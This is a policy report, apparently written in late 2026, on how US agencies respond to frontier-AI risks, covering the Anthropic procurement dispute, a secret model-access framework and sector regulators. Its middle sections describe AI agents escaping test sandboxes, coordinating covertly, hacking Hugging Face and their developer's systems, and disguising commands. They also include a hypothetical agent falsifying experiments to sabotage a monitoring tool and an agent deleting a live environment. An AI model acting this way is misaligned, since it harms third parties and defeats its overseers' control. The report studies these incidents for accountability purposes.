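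| View of the government's motive | Unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | A failed contract negotiation |

The California court's permanent injunction did not help Anthropic under the other statute, so the procurement ban remained. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

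The appeals court's reading could apply well beyond this dispute. National Law Review suggests that a software company might count as a supply-chain risk simply because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress meant to stop sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk a designation. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic in the spring for restricting its model too much, Commerce punished it in June for restricting the model too little. The appeals court's ruling means that one agency can exclude a frontier developer for a safeguard that reassures another.

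It is unclear whether the first dispute caused the second. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* also notes the suspicion that the order targeted Anthropic, and says that Commerce could have dispelled that suspicion by publishing its reasons.

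Some evidence suggests that the order was not purely retaliation. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the department that acted was not the Pentagon, which had been in dispute with Anthropic. That department also gave way within three weeks, while the Pentagon was still fighting in court. The best evidence is that OpenAI, which had signed its own classified contract with the Pentagon, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request.

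That comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic, but it could equally reflect Anthropic's refusal of an earlier request, if Sacks is right that there was one. OpenAI also knew by then what might follow a refusal. The GPT-5.6 case makes it likely that officials would have worried about Fable no matter who built it, but bad relations may well have affected how quickly they moved from asking to ordering.

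### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that was supposed to settle how the government would deal with such models. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409. It works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities.
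2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
4. Developers and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which officials cut after industry objected. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or advance approval. The order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury for software flaws and directs prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking.

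The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* finds that the order also does not define a trusted partner or require that models released to trusted partners later be released to the public. A few large companies and the White House could keep a model to themselves indefinitely, and smaller competitors would struggle to join them.

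The agencies were to fill these gaps by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was final, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not published it by mid-October.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. His Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists what the secrecy leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center, argues in full that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets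 a secret standard, helps to choose the first users and can withdraw a model it dislikes, as it did with Anthropic. Conner therefore expects other developers to treat requests as instructions. His main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly only after the administration gave its approval, reported on 8 July.

Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as a preapproval regime that companies cannot really refuse. Conner also worries about favouritism. He argues that without published rules, an administration could give early access to one political party's committee and deny it to the other's.

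The government has a reasonable case too. The executive order does not require developers to submit models, and section 3(c) is explicit on this. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets that clause as ruling out an agency that would approve AI models the way regulators approve drugs. Commerce acted on one company's model after a specific warning, when writing a public rule would have taken months. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked diligently to protect both security and American leadership in AI. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

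Anthropic does not dispute the principle either. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. In June the company complained that the process lacked clear rules and a sound technical basis.

A developer that says no to the government can still lawfully release a model without permission, so it is not licensed in the way a drug maker is. But Commerce has shown that it can stop foreign access to a model by sending a letter, and a developer that can't sort its users by nationality would then have to cut off everyone. For the few companies whose models worry the government, this is little different in practice from needing a licence, as long as they believe Commerce would do it again.

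The legal difference is larger and mostly favours the government. A company refused a formal licence could normally dispute a published standard and appeal the decision. Under the framework, the benchmark is classified, and OpenAI had no order to challenge in court over GPT-5.6.

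## When a model escapes or sabotages its operators: who responds

On 11 July 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its June order against Anthropic, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The breach is probably the best-documented loss-of-control accident so far. The government had issued the June order because of a harm it feared, whereas the breach had an actual victim and the model responsible had escaped its own developer's test.

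### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent worked in a **sandbox**, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. It could install software only from an internal store that all the agents shared.

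The benchmark's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded earlier versions for increasingly elaborate ways of cheating.

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already selling, was also involved.

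### How 700 agents came to attack one company

On 8 July agents began leaving messages for one another in the shared software store. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the main message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

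The agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. About 700 agents joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on 21 July, said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. The agents' messages show that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and the attack seems to have grown out of attempts to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any score.

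The logs are probably about the best evidence investigators will get on Shah and colleagues' question of whether a system knowingly caused harm. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped because the task did not cover Hugging Face, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

The agents also attacked the research systems of their operator, OpenAI, starting on 13 July. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of its computers.

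### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged it. The company shut the intruders out, told law enforcement and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

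The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July, after an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI. By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, the company had missed several earlier chances to act.

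| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board, then advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents crashed the software store, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July |
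| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The failure on 27 June is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. Staff found the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI has since calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That figure is plausible but generous, because the company improved the system after learning what to look for.

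### Other incidents

The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In September it disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the models saw only public information. An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

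Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach the most serious case his company had seen.

### Who acted after the breach

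Seven kinds of body responded in public. Only OpenAI could switch the model off.

| Body | What it did | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Shut out the intruders, told law enforcement and went public on 16 July | Nothing beyond its own systems |
| OpenAI | Locked down the model's weights by 23 July and ended all training and use of it on 25 July | Everything about the model |
| METR and Redwood Research | Spent six days at OpenAI in July and August; published on 26 August | Nothing; they were there by invitation |
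| FBI | Received Hugging Face's report before OpenAI knew its models were responsible | Evidence and arrests, with a judge's approval |
| State attorneys general | Wrote to OpenAI and issued an Alabama subpoena in August; later sued | Documents, and penalties through the courts |
| Senate subcommittee | Sent 16 questions in September; held a hearing on 30 September | Little without a subpoena |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Opened an inquiry in the summer; sent subpoenas on 14 October | Documents and testimony |

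The FBI's role is the hardest to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the bureau before OpenAI realised what had happened. In Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Neither article describes what the FBI then did, and OpenAI's account of its first response mentions no federal instructions. The FBI had no intruder left to pursue once OpenAI had identified its own models as the source.

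METR's investigators saw far more than any official is known to have seen, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR wrote that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. The terms of the review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem, so outsiders did not examine why staff had let the test continue. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement while drafting.

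States moved sooner than most federal bodies. In August a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer-protection law. Several states, including California, have since sued.

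#### The Senate inquiry

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman calling OpenAI's conduct "reckless", particularly its failure to do more once staff knew that agents had gone beyond the test (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He asked for answers to 16 questions and a wide range of internal documents by 1 October. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and given its outside investigators limited visibility (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither article mentions a subpoena, so the company could apparently decide how fully to answer.

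The hearing on 30 September produced proposals for getting information from developers. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, wanted Congress to make developers give their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked for independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced a bill to penalise developers whose agents hack.

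Hawley's inquiry may not survive in its present form, because Democrats take control of the Senate and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). But Murphy's support for the bill suggests that interest in the subject will outlast Hawley's chairmanship. Senators from both parties had also questioned OpenAI separately in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

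#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which polices unfair or deceptive business practices that affect consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. The subpoenas seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget reports that the commission also wants marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from top executives.

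Consumer protection is an awkward basis for investigating an attack on a company by another company's software. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, though Hugging Face later confirmed that the intruders had opened five customer datasets. The FTC probably has a better case over what the companies told the public about their safety, which would explain its interest in marketing. By the start of October it had not said whether it had found a violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

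### No agency in charge

PPD-41 is broad enough to cover the breach, but it did not require any agency to find out why the model had escaped or to decide when OpenAI could safely resume work. OpenAI made those decisions itself. By late August it had kept its largest planned training run on hold and was slowly restarting some research under stricter controls.

The contrast with June is stark:

| | Order against Anthropic | Breach of Hugging Face |
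|---|---|---|
| Known victim | None | Hugging Face, plus users of four other services |
| First compulsory federal step made public | Three days after the model's release | About three months after the attack |
| Form of that step | Licence requirement for every foreign user | Demand for documents |
| Effect on models on sale | Two models withdrawn | None; OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 |

Some of the difference was reasonable. The model mainly responsible in July was an internal research model with no customers, so the government had nothing to take off the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual protections were off when it attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later found that the settings it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI also shut down the research model within about a week of discovering the problem. In June, according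 to David Sacks, officials issued an order only after Anthropic refused a request.

But Commerce could have gone further. Its June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the same reasoning would have allowed it to restrict foreign researchers' access to OpenAI's internal model. There is no public sign that it tried. OpenAI's better relations with the administration may explain this just as well as its cooperation does, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

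Severity alone cannot explain the difference between the two responses, since the incident with a real victim drew the weaker one. Officials also did not use the same power again, as we might expect if they always used the most readily available one. However, the FTC and Alabama did apply consumer law to a hacking incident, another case of using a power designed for something else. The evidence that accidents reduce developers' control is mixed. OpenAI clearly lost standing with Congress and the states, but federal agencies are not known to have taken any decision about its models away from it in the first three months.

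### What the response plans propose

Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended in 2025 that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. The researchers also wanted developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. Governments would consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise the alarm. Under this plan, developers would do most of the immediate work, and governments would make sure that incidents were reported to them.

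Gruetzemacher's plan starts later, once people have lost control and regaining it would be extremely costly. It leaves detection and verification aside. For a system that actively resists, it sets out three classes of response:

- **Class 0:** closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, and the use of other AI against the one that has escaped.
- **Class 1:** shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, in coordination with other countries.
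- **Class 2:** shutting down power or industrial production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction.

The July breach would probably not reach Gruetzemacher's threshold, though OpenAI's measures resembled those in Class 0. But his plan helps explain a mistake OpenAI made. He separates **containment**, which stops the immediate harm, from **threat neutralisation**, which removes the cause before anyone relaxes the containment. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which erased the message board, and restarted the tests without having changed the model's behaviour. Agents had a new message board within about a day. Later that month, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

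| Task | Who would hold it under the plans | Who did it in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as an emergency | Governments and developers together | Nobody |
| Detect the problem | Developers, sharing information with governments | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Escalate it | Developers' staff, with reports to government | OpenAI's staff, too late |
| Contain it | Developers; in the gravest cases, people with national-security authority | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
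| Remove the cause | The same bodies | OpenAI, after failing once |

OpenAI has since adopted a version of the missing escalation rule. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff instead needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI can change the rule at any time, and it would help only if the monitoring detected the danger.

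Neither plan settles who in Washington would authorise the harshest measures, and PPD-41 gives no agency that decision.

### Sabotage with no outside victim

In July another company raised the alarm. Suppose a model harms only its developer.

A frontier developer in San Francisco assigns an agent to run experiments on a new tool for monitoring the company's other agents and restricting what they can do. Over nine weeks the agent runs 240 experiments and alters the results of 40, so that the tool seems to miss attacks it had caught. The team abandons the tool. Two months later, an engineer who wants an example for a talk repeats three of the experiments by hand, and the tool passes all three.

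She first has to show that this was sabotage. If each error had been equally likely to help or hurt the tool, the chance that all 40 would hurt it is about one in a trillion. But a single bug could have pushed every result the same way. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, and those may be unreliable. METR found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it checked from July, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. Her company might have to use AI to read the logs, as METR did, perhaps even the model she suspects.

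#### Who would have to know

Her managers would hear first, and the company's own rules would determine what happened next. A 30-minute rule would not help, because no alert had gone off.

The closest legal duty is in California's Senate Bill 53. Most of its reporting categories require someone to be hurt, but one covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Sabotaging a monitoring tool fits the deception requirement well. The company would have to report the episode to the state if it judged that the risk had materially increased, but it would have a strong incentive to conclude that a tool it had never used could not have prevented a catastrophe.

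If the agent had instead falsified experiments on image compression, its conduct would have been just as deceptive, but this clause would not apply because the agent would not have subverted any control or monitoring. A company could therefore learn that its model falsifies research and have no duty under the clause to tell anyone.

Federal duties are weaker still. Under PPD-41, the developer would be the victim and could ask for help and largely decide whom to notify. CISA's pending reporting rule would probably not apply, because the company had given the agent permission to edit the files. The White House's AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents, but the September accord is voluntary. If the developer had received an FTC subpoena, the episode might come to light, though probably long after it happened.

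Companies appear to leave many incidents undisclosed. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 loss-of-control incidents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article that relays NBC News. No court has tested that claim, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

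#### Who could act

The company could stop the agent, retrain it and check its other work. California's Office of Emergency Services could receive a report of the incident but not inspect the model. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had broken its duty to report. If they learned of the incident, the Commerce Department could try sending another export-control letter, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to demand information.

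Hobbhahn's proposal would help most here, because an independent researcher with an employee's access might have spotted the altered results without waiting for the company to report them. Until Congress adopts something like it, the engineer is the most likely source of such information.

Senate Bill 53 protects an employee from retaliation if her job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on the monitoring team would probably qualify, but a colleague on the image-compression team who found the same evidence might not. If the engineer's managers insisted that the risk was too small to report, she would have to decide whether she was sure enough to contradict them,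 because her protection could also depend on how serious the risk was.

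## AI failures in markets and infrastructure: sector regulators and systemic designation

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so every inquiry led back to it. When an AI system fails inside a bank or an electricity grid, the company running it has usually bought it from someone else. Sector regulators, which each oversee one industry, have years of experience with failures of automated systems, mostly involving software far simpler than a frontier model. With few exceptions, they have directed their actions at the company that used the software.

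### Four earlier failures

On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a target rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs began rapidly trading the contracts with one another, which raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster. Share indices that were already down about 4 percent fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes. Shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value but soon recovered most of it. A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange helped to end the crash.

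The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published this account in September 2010. By then the SEC had approved rules that paused trading in a single share after a sharp price change, and it later replaced them with permanent limits on how far a price can move. These rules bind exchanges and brokers. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had used software to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Regulators had written their rules without knowing about him, and a trading pause works whether or not someone is manipulating the market.

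Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in American shares, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new trading code to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held a discarded function, and a reused setting switched it on. In 45 minutes Knight made about four million unintended trades and lost more than $460 million. Its staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to keep risk controls on their trading. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and report failures but does not cover brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed adding the largest brokers in 2023 and dropped the proposal in 2025.

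In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and later paid federal penalties for incomplete or false reports about the crash. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. That year California passed a law letting police issue notices to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic rules.

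The largest disruption of the four came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta's treatment of passengers, and a CrowdStrike executive apologised to a House subcommittee.

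| Failure | Loss | Who acted, and with what power | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Nearly $1 trillion, mostly regained | SEC and futures regulator: investigation and approval of exchange rules | Trading pauses, then price limits |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | SEC: fine under its 2010 rule on risk controls | Regulation SCI, for exchanges and clearing houses |
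| Cruise, 2023 | One person badly injured; Cruise lost its business | California: permit suspension. Federal agencies: recall and penalties | State law on notices to manufacturers |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About $5.4 billion | Department of Transportation: investigation of Delta | No federal rule for security software |

The responses bear little relation to the amount of harm. Cruise injured one person and lost its right to operate in California within a month, but CrowdStrike stopped airlines and hospitals around the world and kept selling the same product. California could act quickly against Cruise because it could suspend the company's permit, whereas nobody needs a permit to sell security software. In these cases, the severity of an incident therefore explains poorly who gains control afterward, while the availability of a legal instrument explains it well. Cruise was also the only one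 of the four companies that both developed an AI system and ran it for the public.

### Looking for an AI failure in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, a frontier model at first seemed to have caused a failure on this scale for the first time. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide for almost 24 hours. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for about five hours. On 16 November, an outage at JPMorgan Chase also disrupted other banks.

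The evidence so far does not show that an AI model malfunctioned in any of these incidents. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in its gateway servers, a shift in traffic from its Teams service and the failure of barriers meant to contain the problem to one group of servers. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both AI and an attack, and that the Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the customers affected. The FAA was introducing an $875 million AI system for predicting problems in air traffic, but ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that officials said it had nothing to do with the ground stop. Sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed an update to the network connecting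 the air traffic control system.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. New models find security flaws quickly and cheaply, so companies have far more patches to install. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Qualys that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Companies can install emergency patches in core systems within hours, without the usual tests. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of these patches have caused failures. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) describes an interview in which the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave the same explanation for recent banking glitches. His account needs independent support, because a bank would rather blame urgent security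 work than admit to poor testing.

Smaller failures involved an AI system more directly. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled at junctions. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation, and the power cut caused a surge of requests. Asking for help is harmless in a single car, but it blocked streets because the whole fleet did it. That month Waymo also recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles after some had driven past stopped school buses, a problem federal road-safety officials were already investigating.

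The closest case with a general-purpose model is probably a 13-hour outage of one service at Amazon's cloud business, which the Financial Times reported in February 2026. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to a live system, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon attributed the outage to an employee's excessively broad permissions and said it had affected only a cost-reporting tool in one region. By the definitions used here, the case falls between a malfunction and a small loss-of-control accident, because the agent had the access it used but nobody had asked for the deletion. No regulator took public action.

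### Why the supplier stays out of reach

Most sector regulators get their power from a licence, a charter or a mandatory standard. A bank needs a charter to take deposits, and a telephone carrier needs a licence for its airwaves. The regulator can demand records, order changes, impose fines and, in the worst case, stop the company from operating. A developer that sells a model to the bank has no charter, so the regulator has nothing to withhold. The bank must manage the risk by choosing its suppliers carefully and writing good contracts.

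| Regulator | Companies it can act on | Can it reach the developer of a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators | Banks, and firms that perform certain services for them | Perhaps, if the model performs one of those services |
| SEC | Exchanges, brokers and investment advisers | Only as a company with investors, or if it provides a regulated service |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Owners, operators and users of the bulk power grid | No; utilities must manage the risks from their own suppliers |
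| Federal Communications Commission | Telephone and broadcast companies | No, unless the developer becomes one |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | Yes, if it builds the system that drives the car |
| Food and Drug Administration | Makers of medical devices, including software | Yes, if it sells the model for medical use |

This division of responsibility makes practical sense because the bank decides what the model does, how much money it can move and whether a person checks its work. The same model may be harmless when it summarises meetings and dangerous when it approves loans. If a regulator fined the developer for every bad use, the bank would also have less reason to be careful.

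According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three main American bank regulators have asked banks how they limit their AI agents, whether people remain involved in important decisions, and how they would shut down an autonomous system. These are sensible questions, but banks would need the developer's help with some of them. A bank can cut its own connection to a model, but it cannot inspect the training that made the model ignore an instruction, and it may not learn that another customer has seen the same fault.

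American bank regulators can reach further under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets them examine companies that do certain work for banks, such as bookkeeping and data processing, as if the bank were doing the work itself. They already use it to examine large payment processors. A model that screens payments or posts transactions might fall within the Act, whereas a chatbot that drafts emails probably would not. Since 2022 these service companies have also had to tell their bank customers about an incident that disrupts covered services for four hours or more. The Act could therefore let regulators examine an AI developer, but only through a service it performs for a bank, and it would not let them decide what the developer trains or releases.

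The Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were telephoning banks within minutes of the JPMorgan outage, according to one of the unnamed sources in the November Khaleej Times article. They asked whether the problem was contained, whether it was an attack and what the banks were telling customers. The Comptroller's office also planned a detailed review. If a developer's model had been at fault, the bank would have been the one explaining it to the government. The developer would have kept control of the model and lost some business. It might have lost little standing in Washington, because few officials would have dealt with it.

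### Ten banks and one model

Supervising banks one at a time works badly when they all depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten banks use AI models to screen payments, and each bank has a 1 percent chance in any year of a model failure bad enough to stop payments for a day. (The 1 percent is invented, since nobody has good data on such failures.)

If ten banks each use their own unrelated model and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten avoid failure is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. At least one bank therefore fails in about 9.6 percent of years. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion.

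Now suppose all ten banks use the same model, and any severe fault in it affects every bank. Such a fault occurs in only 1 percent of years, but when it does, no bank can process payments.

| Arrangement | At least one bank fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 9.6% of years | Almost never |
| Two models, each used by five banks | 2.0% of years | 0.01% of years |
| One shared model | 1% of years | 1% of years |

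The average number of bank failures is the same in every row, one every ten years. A supervisor who examined the banks separately would find the same 1 percent risk at each and might even prefer the shared model, because years with any failures are much rarer.

The difference is that simultaneous failures do more harm. When one bank's payments stop, customers can use another bank, and the other banks can lend it cash. Neither is possible when all ten stop. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of banks affected, so that ten failures at once are 100 times as bad as one. On that assumption, the shared model causes about nine times as much harm in an average year as ten unrelated models. It would be the better choice only if it failed less often than about once in 900 years, compared with once in 100 years for each of the separate models. A large developer with many engineers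 might be that much more reliable than ten banks building their own systems, but a regulator would need to know the failure rate to judge, and the developer has the evidence.

Real banks would fall between these extremes. If half of each bank's 1 percent risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, at least one bank would fail in about 5.4 percent of years and all ten in about 0.5 percent. Halving the shared part of the risk halves the chance that all ten fail, but that chance is still far higher than with unrelated models. Buying from several developers may not even halve the shared risk. Developers train on similar data and use similar methods, so their models may share flaws. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong in one large set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer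 60 percent of the time.

The JPMorgan outage suggests that failures can also spread between banks that share only a payment network, so the figure for unrelated models is too optimistic as well. In markets, the danger is that programs will make the same trade. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve warning that firms using similar models could buy or sell in step and worsen price swings in a crisis. This could happen even if all the models worked as intended. The Flash Crash pauses would still interrupt such a sell-off, but pausing an exchange would not help ten banks whose payment systems had stopped.

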